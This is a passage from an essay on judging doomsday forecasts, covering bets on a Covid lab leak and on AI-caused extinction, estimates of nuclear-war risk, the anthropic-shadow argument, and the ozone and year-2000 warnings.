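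Neither man thought that this settled the matter. Rees told Ridley that the odds had tilted towards a laboratory origin, and Pinker put the probability of one at 0.6, even though he had won by betting against such an event. In *Betting men*, a letter to the *Spectator*, Pinker (2024) called the bet's original wording "too-vague-to-settle" and accepted that his victory did not resolve the scientific question.

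Specialists favour an animal origin more strongly than the two bettors do. A panel of 27 scientists advising the World Health Organization concluded that the weight of the evidence suggests a spillover from animals, though WHO (2025) reported that China had still not supplied hundreds of early genetic sequences or details of the Wuhan laboratories' work. In Nature's *COVID's origins* (2026), 23 of the panel's members repeated that the origin could not be certain without more data. The dispute continued in July 2026, when Michigan Public's *Animal spillover?* (2026) reported that virologists saw "overwhelming evidence" of an animal origin, while some American intelligence agencies had low to moderate confidence in an accidental leak.

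Rees had given a number and a deadline, but his forecast still can't be scored with confidence because he also specified a cause, and nobody could establish whether the Covid-19 pandemic had that cause. A forecaster who gave his event a 5% chance in 2017 has a Brier score of either 0.0025 or 0.9025, depending on how the pandemic began in Wuhan.

### Paying before the end of the world

A pessimist who bets on extinction could never collect afterwards, so when the economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky made such a bet in January 2017, Caplan, the optimist, paid first. Under the terms published in Caplan (2017), he gave Yudkowsky $100 at once, and Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control has ended the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still alive on the Earth's surface then. He also wins if a person deliberately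 uses an AI to end the world.

At first sight the terms imply a probability of 50%. If *p* is the chance of doom, Yudkowsky expects to repay $200 × (1 − *p*), which is less than the $100 he received whenever *p* is above one half. But $100 in 2017 is worth more than $100 in 2030, even after inflation. If a person values money now over later money at a rate of *r* a year, the break-even point over *n* years is where

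200 × (1 − *p*) = 100 × (1 + *r*)^*n*

so that *p* = 1 − (1 + *r*)^*n* / 2. The pessimist gains in expectation if his own probability is above this figure, and the optimist gains if his is below it.

In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) announced a second bet with the same structure. He paid $250 to Greg Colbourn, who is also very worried about AI, in return for $500, adjusted for inflation, on the same date in 2030. The break-even probabilities for the two bets, counting the second as four years, are as follows.

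| Yearly rate, after inflation | Yudkowsky's bet (13 years) | Colbourn's bet (4 years) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% | 46% |
| 5.5% | about 0% | 38% |
| 10% | none: the terms favour the borrower even if doom is impossible | 27% |

Even these figures hold only if each man would otherwise spend the money straight away. If Caplan would have invested it, the probability of doom doesn't affect his choice, because his investments would be as worthless after the end of the world as Yudkowsky's promise. He only has to compare what each would pay if the world survives. Caplan recognized this and called the 2017 wager primarily a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, the rate at which $100 doubles in 13 years. The probability wouldn't matter to Yudkowsky either if he could borrow from a bank. The economist Scott Sumner asked under Caplan's post how the bet differed from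 any other loan, since nobody would have to pay off a mortgage after the apocalypse.

The risk that Caplan won't be paid distorts the figure further. Yudkowsky might die, forget or refuse to pay. The terms pass the debt to his main heir, but only if the heir inherits more than $200 from him. If there is a 20% chance that Caplan is never paid even though the world survives, the break-even probability at a rate of 2% falls from 35% to about 19%. One commenter thought that whether both sides would remember and bother to settle mattered most to the bet's value, and another pointed out that Yudkowsky's reliability as a debtor might depend on how worried he became about AI.

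Yudkowsky also warned readers not to take the bet as a firm statement of his beliefs. In 2016 he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars, one on a Go match between a champion and a computer and one on Donald Trump's election, while Caplan kept winning his. Yudkowsky thought it would be funny to exploit Caplan's record by getting him to bet that the world would survive.

*I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* describes a bet on similar terms, in which the optimist paid Colbourn €10,000, with the end of 2027 as the deadline. Colbourn thought that AI matching human abilities was at most five years away and would bring doom with a probability of about 90%. The optimist put the risk of extinction at one in ten million a year. Both could accept the same terms because each was far from the break-even point, so the bet shows which side of that point each man is on but almost nothing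 about how far he is from it.

Caplan argues that people who really believed in AI doom would borrow as much as they could and enjoy their last years, and says he has never met one who claims to do so. This is a fair challenge to somebody who gives doom a 90% chance within two years, but it is much weaker against a lower or later forecast. Based on expected repayments alone, a person who puts the chance at 20% over four years should be willing to pay about 5.7% a year in extra interest, which is less than many personal loans cost. That person also has an 80% chance of surviving and still owing the debt. Anyone who sets money aside to repay it gives up the enjoyment that was supposed to justify borrowing.

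### The record of failed doomsday predictions

People often cite the famines Ehrlich predicted to argue that people have always predicted doom and have always been wrong. Pinker made this broader argument in his case against Rees, saying that doomsday predictions are easy to make and have all proved false. He attributed such predictions to what he called moral market forces, which make pessimists look serious and responsible and optimists look complacent.

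Any judgment of these forecasts depends heavily on which warnings are counted. Ehrlich's was hardly an extinction forecast. About 3.5 billion people were alive in 1968, so the "hundreds of millions" of deaths he predicted might not even have reached a tenth of humanity. Rees's bet concerned a million casualties, or about one person in 8,000. The old fears about trains and electricity that are now cited as predictions of the end of the world were usually smaller worries, such as the fear of some Victorian doctors that railway travel drove passengers mad. Pinker's own example, the year 2000 computer bug, should not be counted with baseless warnings, because people heeded the warning and programmers spent years repairing the problem.

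The list also tends to leave out warnings that came true. Engineers at the company that built the space shuttle Challenger's booster rockets argued against launching in the cold the night before the shuttle broke apart in 1986. Planners had described the flooding of New Orleans before Hurricane Katrina caused it in 2005. Alongside Simon's victory, Meadows cites a $100 bet on global warming between the climate scientist James Hansen and a sceptic, Hugh Ellsaesser. Hansen won within six months, when 1990 turned out to be the warmest year on record by all three agreed measures. Ellsaesser thought he had "lucked out". Failed reassurances are just as easy to find. The economist Irving Fisher declared in October 1929 that share prices had reached a permanently high plateau, days before the crash.

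Since survivors can list only failed forecasts of extinction, such a list can't show them how dangerous their past was. Imagine a thousand civilisations, each of which hears ten warnings of extinction, and suppose that every warning has a 10% chance of being right. About 350 of them survive all ten. Historians in each of the 350 can truthfully report that the doomsayers have been wrong ten times out of ten. Now imagine another thousand in which every warning is nonsense. All of them survive, and their historians report exactly the same thing. (Whether the fact of survival is itself evidence of safety is a harder question, which philosophers discuss under the name of the anthropic shadow.)

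The argument is right that a prediction of doom alone should not worry anybody, because people predict doom whether or not it is near, so the likelihood ratio of such a prediction is close to one. The reasons behind the prediction may deserve more attention. Ehrlich's failure counts against a new forecast to the extent that the new one repeats his mistake of projecting a danger forward without accounting for how people would respond. Simon's case is also limited, because the responses he relied on work by trial and error. Scarcity pushes up a price, people notice, and they spend years developing a substitute. Anyone who expects the same process to prevent an extinction has to show that the warning signs would come early enough and that people would survive the first serious failure and be able to learn from it.

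## Forecasts of nuclear war since 1945

People cannot learn to avoid nuclear war by trial and error if the first error kills hundreds of millions of them. Writers and scientists have predicted such a war since the first bombs fell. In December 1960 the British novelist C. P. Snow, in *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*, told an audience of American scientists that if states refused to restrict their nuclear arms, "within, at the most, ten years, some of those bombs are going off." Snow, who had trained as a scientist and spent twenty years as a government official, called this a certainty and said he was speaking as responsibly as he could.

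Snow's forecast was for a world with no agreement to stop nuclear tests and a faster arms race, in which China and several other states would have bombs within six years. Only some of this happened. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests except those underground. China tested its first bomb in 1964, but few other countries followed. The superpowers kept building warheads, and the world had roughly twice as many in 1970 as in 1960. Arguably, the treaty took the world off the path Snow described, in which case the conditions of his forecast were never met. Otherwise the forecast failed, because from 1960 to the end of 1970 nuclear weapons exploded only in tests.

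Snow thought he knew "with the certainty of statistical truth" that if enough states made enough weapons, some would blow up through accident, folly or madness. He was right about the very long run, since any constant risk, however small, eventually adds up to near certainty. But this doesn't show when an explosion will happen. At a risk of 1% a year, the chance of at least one explosion takes about 460 years to reach 99%. Reaching 99% in ten years would require a risk of about 37% a year, and Snow gave no grounds for a rate that high. His certainty did make his advice easier to accept. He said, "Between a risk and a certainty, a sane man does not hesitate", but a sane man might well hesitate if both options were only risks.

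Later forecasters were more careful. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger et al., 2024) lists several earlier surveys, including one that Senator Richard Lugar's office published in 2005. The median answer of its 79 security experts was a 10% chance of a nuclear attack within five years and 20% within ten. No attack had occurred by 2015, but this is only weak evidence against their forecast. The median ten-year forecast implied an 80% chance of no attack, and a forecast of 2% would have implied 98%, so the outcome shifts the odds toward the lower forecast by a factor of only about 1.2.

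Snow was wrong to be certain, but the world may also have been lucky. Finding out how lucky requires estimating the risk of nuclear war during those years.

### Eighty-one quiet years

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, a span of 81 years by the end of 2026. If the annual risk of such use is a constant *r*, the chance of 81 years without it is (1 − *r*)^81.

| Yearly risk | Chance of 81 quiet years | Chance of at least one war in the next 100 years |
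|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |
| 1% | 44% | 63% |
| 2.2% (20% in ten years) | 16% | 89% |
| 5% | 1.6% | 99% |

Eighty-one years without nuclear war are about 28 times as probable if the annual risk is 1% as if it is 5%, so anyone who began by thinking the two equally likely should now favour 1% by about 28 to 1. But the same years favour 0.1% over 1% by only about two to one. They are therefore strong evidence against a very high risk but weak evidence about whether the risk is low or moderate. That difference matters, as the last column shows. *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (Bunn, 2026) also warns that even an annual risk of one in a thousand adds up over the long term.

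A single estimate requires a prior, a view of which risks were plausible before looking at the record. A uniform prior treats every yearly risk from 0% to 100% as equally likely. Laplace's rule of succession then gives an average estimate of 1/83, or about 1.2%, with a 5% chance that the true figure is above 3.6%. But a uniform prior is an odd starting point, because it puts half its weight on yearly risks above 50%. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, puts more weight on risks near 0% and 100%, and gives an average of about 0.6%, roughly half the first estimate, from the same evidence.

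The estimate also depends on where the count begins. Including 1945 makes the record one nuclear war in 82 years, and the uniform prior then gives 2.4%. The usual reason for leaving 1945 out is that only one country had the bomb then and nobody could retaliate.

The biggest assumption is that the risk is constant, which it surely wasn't. According to Bunn, President Kennedy guessed that the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had a one in three chance of ending in nuclear war. If he was right, and the risk in each of the other 80 years was 0.5%, the chance of getting through all 81 years without nuclear war was 45%, almost exactly the same as with a constant 1% annual risk. The absence of nuclear war therefore limits plausible estimates of the total risk since 1945, but it is weak evidence of when the risk was high. It doesn't rule out a recent rise either. If the risk had been 0.5% a year until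 three years ago and 5% a year since, the chance of avoiding nuclear war throughout would still be 58%.

### The submarine and the satellite

Historians can try to do better by looking at occasions when war nearly started. In two of the best-known cases, the outcome depended on the decisions of individual Soviet officers.

On 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban crisis, American warships found the Soviet submarine B-59 in the Atlantic and dropped small explosive charges to make it surface. The Americans did not know it carried a nuclear torpedo. The crew had been out of contact with Moscow, the batteries were running down and the heat inside was extreme. In the best-known account, from a signals intelligence officer on the submarine, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have begun and ordered his men to ready the nuclear torpedo. Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of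 the submarine's brigade, happened to be aboard and helped to calm him down. The submarine surfaced. Witnesses disagree about how close Savitsky came to firing.

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a command centre near Moscow when a new satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and he did not trust the new system. The satellites had in fact detected sunlight reflected from high clouds.

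These stories can be read as evidence that the world has come close to war and survived by luck, or that the safeguards, including sensible officers, work. Counting incidents doesn't settle which reading is better. Suppose historians agree on ten near misses in 81 years, none of which led to war. Laplace's rule gives a 1/12 chance that the next one will. Multiplying this by the rate of ten in 81 years gives a risk of about 1.0% a year. If historians find 50 near misses instead, the rate is five times as high, but the chance per incident drops to 1/52, so the risk is about 1.2% a year. A longer list therefore barely changes the estimate, which stays close to the one based only on the number of years without war.

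Near misses add information only if one can judge how close each came to war. If Petrov had reported a real attack, his superiors would still have had to decide what to do, and their ground radars would have shown no missiles. But they would have had only minutes, and relations were very bad, as a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner that month. B-59 had fewer checks left, and nobody had put Arkhipov on board to restrain the captain. B-59 is therefore the better evidence of high risk, although an American president might not have answered one torpedo with all-out war.

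As a rough illustration, if Savitsky had a 10% chance of firing, and firing had a 50% chance of leading to nuclear war, the incident carried a 5% risk of nuclear war. That is alarming for one afternoon, but spread over 81 years it adds only 0.06 percentage points to the average yearly risk. With twenty incidents as bad, the chance of avoiding nuclear war in all of them would be about 36%.

Other accidents are better evidence that safeguards worked. In 1966 and 1968, American bombers carrying hydrogen bombs crashed in Spain and Greenland. The conventional explosives in some of the bombs went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion, because engineers had designed the bombs not to produce one if those explosives detonated by accident. This safeguard prevented something close to the accident Snow had in mind.

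The list of known incidents probably overstates the danger in some ways and understates it in others. Storytellers prefer dramatic versions, which exaggerate the danger. But governments keep such incidents secret, and the public did not learn until 2002 how serious the B-59 incident may have been, so there may be others that remain unknown to the public.

### The anthropic shadow

A more basic objection to being reassured by the lack of past catastrophes is that if one had killed everyone, nobody would be alive to look back on it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that survivors therefore underestimate the risk of the worst disasters.

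Take some past period in which a catastrophe had probability *P*, and let *Q* be the chance that humanity survives if it happens. By Bayes' rule, people who are alive afterwards should find that the catastrophe happened with probability

*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*)

The top line is the chance that it happened and people survived, and the bottom line is the chance that people are still around at all. Dividing *P* by this fraction gives what Ćirković and colleagues call the overconfidence parameter:

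η = (1 − *P* + *PQ*) / *Q*

Ćirković and colleagues give the example of a giant volcanic eruption that has a 50% chance of happening and that humanity has a 10% chance of surviving. Of 1,000 planets in this position, 500 would have no eruption, and people would survive on 50 of the other 500. That leaves 550 inhabited planets, of which 50, or one in eleven, have an eruption in their past. The true chance of an eruption was one in two, which is 5.5 times as high. This ratio grows without limit as the chance of survival, *Q*, approaches zero, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that history cannot be used to estimate the probability of events that would certainly extinguish humanity.

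Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but not the conclusion. The factor of 5.5 applies to someone who already knows the true risk and wants to predict what survivors will find in their past. Real survivors instead know what they have found and want to infer the risk. They also know that they have survived, which is evidence that the risk is low.

An example shows how the two effects cancel out. Suppose a million planets each have a 50% chance of an eruption in each period, another million each have a one-in-eleven chance, and the inhabitants survive an eruption 10% of the time.

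| After 11 periods | Dangerous planets (1 in 2) | Safer planets (1 in 11) |
|---|---|---|
| Still inhabited | about 1,390 | about 391,000 |
| Inhabited, with exactly one past eruption | about 540 | about 38,600 |

A person who finds one eruption in eleven periods is 72 times as likely to live on a safer planet, where the true risk is also one in eleven, as on a dangerous one. This is so even though 39% of the inhabited dangerous planets have had exactly one eruption, compared with 10% of the inhabited safer ones, most of which have had none, because so few of the dangerous planets still have inhabitants. The deadliness of eruptions doesn't affect the ratio. If eruptions were harmless, about 5,400 dangerous planets and 386,000 safer ones would have had exactly one, which is again 72 to 1.

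Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies the Earth from a safe distance. She could have discovered that an eruption had wiped out humanity, which no human could have done. But if she and a human know the same facts about the Earth's history, Thomas sees no reason for their estimates to differ. He expects controversy over a different step, where he compares the Martian to someone estimating a coin's bias from many flips. Eruptions, unlike ordinary coin flips, affect how many people ever live, and philosophers disagree about whether a person's own existence is evidence of how many people there are. *A Pin and a Balloon*, a paper on runaway global warming, still defends the anthropic shadow against three of the standard objections.

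If Thomas is right, survival is some evidence that the warnings were baseless. Of the imaginary civilisations that heard ten warnings of extinction, about 35% survived if the warnings were serious, and all survived if they were baseless. A survivor who at first thought serious and baseless warnings equally likely should now favour baseless ones by nearly three to one.

For nuclear war the dispute makes little practical difference, because most nuclear wars would leave many people alive to study them. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median specialist put the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 8%, and the chance that they would cause extinction at 0.55%. The ratio of these figures suggests that humanity would survive such a war about 93% of the time. With *P* at 50% and *Q* at 93%, η is 1.04, so even on the view of Ćirković and colleagues the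 correction is about 4%. If *Q* instead stands for the share of people left alive, a war that killed half of humanity would give a factor of 1.5. Ćirković and colleagues were writing mainly about natural hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes.

### What forecasters say now

Besides the number of years without nuclear war, specialists can consider factors such as relations between the nuclear powers and the reliability of their warning systems. Williams and colleagues asked 110 specialists and 41 superforecasters to estimate the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The table compares their estimates with earlier ones, including those from surveys by Tetlock and colleagues, and gives the yearly risk each implies.

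| Year | Event | Who answered | Median forecast | Risk per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Use in combat by 2047 | 11 experts | 29% | 0.68% |
| 2005 | Nuclear attack within ten years | 79 experts | 20% | 2.2% |
| 2022 | At least 10% of humanity killed by 2100 | 12 experts | 8% | 0.11% |
| 2022 | The same | 88 superforecasters | 4% | 0.05% |
| 2024 | At least 10 million killed before 2045 | 110 experts | 5% | about 0.26% |
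| 2024 | The same | 41 superforecasters | 1% | about 0.05% |
| 2024 | The same | US public | 10% | about 0.5% |

The forecasts cover different events, so the fall in the last column doesn't mean that experts have become less worried. A single bomb in one city would count as an attack in the 2005 forecast but probably not as a catastrophe in the 2024 one. This difference also helps explain why the recent figures are well below the 1.2% from the quiet years, a figure that covers any use in war.

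Unlike the simple calculation, these forecasts don't assume a constant risk. The median expert in 2024 gave a 25% chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030, and thought that an invasion would roughly double the risk of catastrophe. An expert who starts at 5% would therefore raise the estimate to 10% if China invades and, to be consistent, should lower it to about 3.3% if 2030 passes without an invasion. The median expert also thought that six policies together, including a secure communications network for leaders in a crisis, would halve the risk.

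Some widely quoted figures give the share of people who expect a war, not the probability of one. In the Atlantic Council's *Welcome to 2036* (2026), 40% of the strategists surveyed foresaw another world war within ten years, but the average probability they would give could be much higher or lower. In February 2024, 67% of American adults called a nuclear war within ten years fairly or very likely, yet the public sample in the study by Williams and colleagues gave a median probability of only 10% for a catastrophe within twenty years. The second question asked about a more severe event, but people also use words like "likely" loosely. In a 2018 survey that Williams and colleagues cite, readers took "a real possibility" to mean anything from 20% to 80%.

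Numerical forecasts can also differ widely. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes eight forecasters with excellent records who, in March 2022, estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon over London in the following month. Their estimates ranged from one in 5,000 to one in 20 billion. In *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, a forecasting project from the same year, the combined estimate for a full-scale nuclear war starting in 2022 was 0.35%, and forecasters thought escalation was most likely to come from an accident or a false alarm. According to Bunn, American agencies saw a 50% chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if Ukraine's counteroffensive threatened Crimea. That forecast can't be scored because the Ukrainian advance stopped short of Crimea.

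Ezra Karger, who helped to run both the 2022 tournament and the 2024 study, said in an interview that researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). People still rely on such forecasts because they have nothing better. In October 2026 a commission set up by the medical journal *The Lancet* warned of a "non-zero" risk that nuclear war would cause human extinction this century, a claim that no outcome could prove wrong. *Is The World Ending?* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the commission turned to the 2022 tournament for probabilities.

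It will not soon be clear from the historical record whether the experts' 5% or the superforecasters' 1% is more accurate. If those probabilities had applied throughout the nuclear age, the 81 years without a nuclear catastrophe would favour the superforecasters by only about 1.2 to 1. A ratio of ten to one would require some 1,100 such years.

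## Ozone loss and the year 2000 bug

Snow's forecast of nuclear explosions may have failed because governments signed a test-ban treaty, or it may never have been a good forecast. The same doubt applies to two later warnings, about the ozone layer and computers in the year 2000. Governments and companies spent years acting on both, and the worst did not happen in either case.

If that action prevented the worst, the warnings were self-defeating forecasts, which the sociologist Robert Merton described in 1936. One of his examples was Karl Marx's prediction that workers would grow ever poorer, which encouraged them to organise and so helped prevent that outcome.

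When people act on a warning, a good outcome is only weak evidence that the warning was a false alarm. Suppose countermeasures against a real danger have an 80% chance of working. The probability of avoiding disaster is then 80% if the warning was sound and close to 100% if it was baseless, so a good outcome favours "baseless" by only about 1.25 to 1. To learn more, one has to estimate what would have happened if nobody had acted.

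### How chlorofluorocarbons destroy ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule instead of two. A layer of it high in the atmosphere absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation, which can cause skin cancer. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are compounds of chlorine, fluorine and carbon that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foams. They hardly react with anything near the ground, so they last long enough for air currents to carry them up to the ozone layer.

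In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that ultraviolet light would break CFCs apart at that height and release chlorine atoms, which would then destroy ozone in two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

A chlorine atom removes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule. That oxygen atom then combines with a free oxygen atom, leaving the chlorine able to react with ozone again. A single chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before another reaction removes it from this cycle.

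Rowland and Molina estimated that ozone would eventually fall by 7% to 13% if emissions continued at the same rate. Later estimates varied as chemists measured the reactions more accurately. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences expected an eventual loss of 16.5%, but in 1984 it expected only 2% to 4%.

A year later, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that the ozone over their station at Halley had thinned by about a third each October. No model had predicted this, because the models covered only reactions between gases, and most of the chlorine at that height is normally held in compounds that do not destroy ozone. NOAA (2026), the American weather and ocean agency, explains that a ring of wind around Antarctica traps air cold enough for clouds to form in the stratosphere. The chlorine compounds react on the cloud particles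 and release their chlorine, and the spring sunlight then sets off rapid ozone loss. Although the chemists had been right about chlorine, their forecasts had been too optimistic.

Some scientists thought that winds or solar activity had caused the hole. Researchers tested this in August and September 1987 by flying instruments into the hole, and found that chlorine monoxide (ClO) rose steeply just where ozone fell. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals, on 16 September that year, before the researchers published their results. It originally required developed countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs, but later amendments turned this into an almost complete ban. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty, countries have now phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances.

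### The world avoided

In *What would have happened to the ozone layer...?*, Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009) simulated the atmosphere without any controls on CFCs, which they called the "world avoided". One aim was to see whether modern models would confirm the huge ozone losses scientists had feared in the 1980s.

Newman and colleagues' model calculated chemistry, sunlight, temperature and winds together, because ozone loss changes temperature and winds, which affect how fast more ozone disappears. In a 2008 draft of the paper, they describe four kinds of simulation. One used the chemicals actually present in the past, another used the levels expected under the treaty, and a third held chlorine at its 1960 level. In the fourth, the world avoided, production of CFCs and related chemicals grew by 3% a year from 1974, as if nobody had discovered the danger.

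By 2020 the simulated world had lost 17% of its 1980 ozone, and by 2065 67%. Severe losses near the poles lasted all year. Over the tropics, ozone in the lower stratosphere held steady until about 2053 and then fell almost to zero within five years, because the air had become cold enough for the reactions that cause the Antarctic ozone hole. By 2060 the radiation that causes sunburn had more than doubled in summer at northern mid-latitudes.

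Growth of 3% a year was a cautious assumption for the early years, as CFC production had been growing by 12% to 17% a year before 1974. But over 91 years, 3% growth multiplies production almost fifteenfold. Even without the treaty, people would probably have cut back once they saw the damage. Bans on CFCs in spray cans had slowed the growth by the late 1970s, although production was rising again by 1980. The 67% is therefore a forecast for a world that never responded, and one that responded later would probably have lost less ozone.

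Nobody can measure the ozone in a world without the treaty, but measurements can test parts of the calculation. The model reproduced past ozone levels well, though its values were slightly too high and its Antarctic winds lasted too long. A simpler model gave similar results for a world without the treaty. If chlorine and bromine from these chemicals cause the ozone hole, the hole should shrink as they decline. *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, from the UN's weather agency (WMO), reports that ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica have dropped by about a third since their peak around 2000, relative to their level before the hole appeared.

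The size of the hole varies greatly with the weather, so a single year's hole can't prove or refute recovery. In 2025 the ozone shortfall peaked at 36.7 million tons, 27% below the average for 1990–2010, according to WMO (2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh-largest by area in 48 years of monitoring, because the winds around Antarctica were unusually strong. Paul Newman, who led the simulation study, told NOAA that the 2026 hole could have been one to two million square miles larger if chemical levels had been the same as in 2000. He also sees the hole's later formation in the season in recent years as a sign of healing.

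The official 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, if policies stayed in place. The next assessment's full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). In November 2026 NOAA and NASA scientists still expected the ozone layer to recover later this century.

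That recovery depends partly on a reassuring forecast that has since failed. The treaty exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw materials for other products. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) explain that its negotiators assumed only 0.5% of these would escape into the air and that production would decline. In fact the leakage is about 3.6%, and use rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). At current rates this could delay recovery at mid-latitudes by 6 to 11 years, with a central estimate of 7, until about 2073. (That date is so much later than 2040 that the study presumably measures recovery differently from the official assessment.)

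### Two digits for the year

The year 2000 bug arose because programmers saved space, when computer memory was expensive, by storing only the last two digits of a year. To find the age in 1999 of someone born in 1965, a program subtracted 65 from 99 and got 34. A year later it would subtract 65 from 0 and get −65. Other programs would put the newest records first in a list meant to start with the oldest, or reject a bank card because it seemed to have expired in 1900.

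The year 2000 bug was real. In 1992 a school in Minnesota invited a 104-year-old woman to join its kindergarten because its records gave her year of birth as 88. In 1997 Chrysler set the clocks forward at one of its car plants as a test, and the security system would not let anyone out.

People disagreed about how far such failures would spread. Edward Yardeni, a prominent economist at Deutsche Bank, put the chance of a global recession at 70%. Gary North, a Christian writer who ran a widely read website on the bug, expected banks and power grids to fail and civilisation to break down. Many people were especially worried about chips embedded in pumps, valves and other equipment, because the chips would be hard to find and replace.

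The consultancy Gartner estimated that repairs would cost the world between $300 billion and $600 billion. The US Department of Commerce put American spending at about $100 billion, or $365 per resident. When the date came, there were few serious failures. The Pentagon could not process images from some of its spy satellites for several hours. A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them were wrongly told that they had a low risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

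### Countries and firms that did little

Italy, Russia and South Korea spent far less on repairs than the United States or Britain. The US State Department was so concerned that it allowed non-essential embassy staff to leave Russia and Ukraine before the new year. But the countries that spent less had no more trouble than those that had spent heavily.

The economist John Quiggin, who thinks most of the spending was unnecessary, points to similar evidence from within the United States. An estimated 1.5 million small businesses had made no repairs, yet on the first working day of 2000 the federal agency for small businesses received about 40 calls reporting computer problems, roughly the usual number. Only 28% of schools had their most important systems ready by September 1999, yet schools also had few problems.

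Defenders of the repairs reply that those who did nothing benefited from work done elsewhere. Microsoft and other suppliers corrected their products for all their customers, so a shop in Naples that bought a new computer in 1999 probably got repaired software with it. Countries that started late could copy others' methods, and many had fewer old programs to repair. In the same way, an unvaccinated child is unlikely to catch measles in a town where everyone else is vaccinated, but this doesn't show that the vaccine is useless.

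The comparison therefore shows roughly how much a country or firm gained from its own repairs once others had made theirs, but not what would have happened if nobody had repaired anything. Still, Microsoft could not correct a payroll program that an Italian ministry had written for itself, or a chip inside a Russian power station. If such systems had been as dangerous as North believed, at least some of the places that made few repairs should have had major failures. That they didn't is strong evidence against his forecast of collapse. It is much weaker evidence about the old programs that ran American banks, which programmers repaired thoroughly and whose failure would have done far more damage.

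Much of the spending may have been sensible even if the forecasts of collapse were baseless. The American repairs would have paid for themselves in expectation if they had removed a 10% chance of a $1 trillion loss, though nobody knows whether the chance was that high.

The year 2000 bug forecasts rested only partly on a tested mechanism. Engineers could show that a particular program would fail, much as chemists could show that chlorine destroys ozone. But they had no comparable test of the claim that many such failures would bring down an economy, and they had not checked any model of an economy with unrepaired programs against real events. Offices routinely cope with computer failures by restarting machines, doing the work on paper or calling a programmer. For society to collapse, the failures would have had to spread faster than people could deal with them, and the most pessimistic forecasters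 simply assumed that they would.

Analysts had expected about a quarter of the year 2000 bug's problems to appear before 2000, because many programs handle future dates and many organisations began their 2000 financial year in 1999. Little went wrong, even in organisations that had not finished their repairs, which should have made the forecasters less worried. By contrast, the ozone damage found in 1985 was worse than the models had predicted.

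### Forecasts with and without a response

A warner can avoid much of this confusion by giving one probability for what will happen if nobody acts and another for what will happen if people do. The overall forecast then also depends on how likely people are to act:

P(harm) = P(action) × P(harm if people act) + P(no action) × P(harm if nobody acts)

Suppose a scientist thinks a chemical has a 90% chance of causing serious harm if nobody acts and a 5% chance if governments ban it. She also thinks a ban is 80% likely, so her overall forecast is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 90%, or 22%. She could truthfully tell the public 90%, 22% or 5%, and would sound like an alarmist or an optimist depending on which she chose.

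Governments need the first and last of these figures to decide whether a ban is worthwhile. If the risk were 90% without a ban and 85% with one, she would be just as pessimistic about inaction, but the case for the ban would be much weaker. The figures must also reflect the ban's own effect. Houses with fire engines outside are more likely to burn down than other houses, but sending the engines away would not make them safer. Likewise, governments may be more likely to ban especially dangerous chemicals, so harm could be common where there are bans even if the bans work.

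Separate figures also make it easier to see who is qualified to give which forecast. Knowing what chlorine would do did not make the ozone chemists experts on whether governments would cooperate. Richard Stolarski, a scientist who worked on the world-avoided simulation, told NASA Earth Observatory that the Montreal Protocol had worked better than he expected and that he had been "pretty naive about the politics".

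Suppose a forecaster gives a 5% chance of harm if governments ban a chemical and a 90% chance if they don't. If they ban it and no harm follows, the 5% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.0025. The 90% forecast can't be scored, because nobody tested what would happen without a ban. It has to rest on other evidence, such as laboratory work, damage before the ban, or what happened in places without one.

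Without such evidence, a forecaster can defend almost any failed forecast by claiming to have prevented the disaster, so no outcome would count against the forecast. Ehrlich's claim that his warnings helped to prevent the famines has this weakness. The philosopher Hans Jonas thought it unjust to mock people whose warnings had worked, but one first has to establish that they did. Forecasters can help by saying beforehand how much action would be enough and what they expect to happen in places that do less.

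North can't use this defence, because he had insisted that programmers could not repair the world's computers in time. He predicted that civilisation would collapse despite attempts to fix the bug, and it did not. Yardeni, too, put the chance of a recession at 70% when companies were already making repairs. One year without a recession does not refute his forecast, but that outcome was about three times as likely under a forecast of 5%.

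## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and its successors

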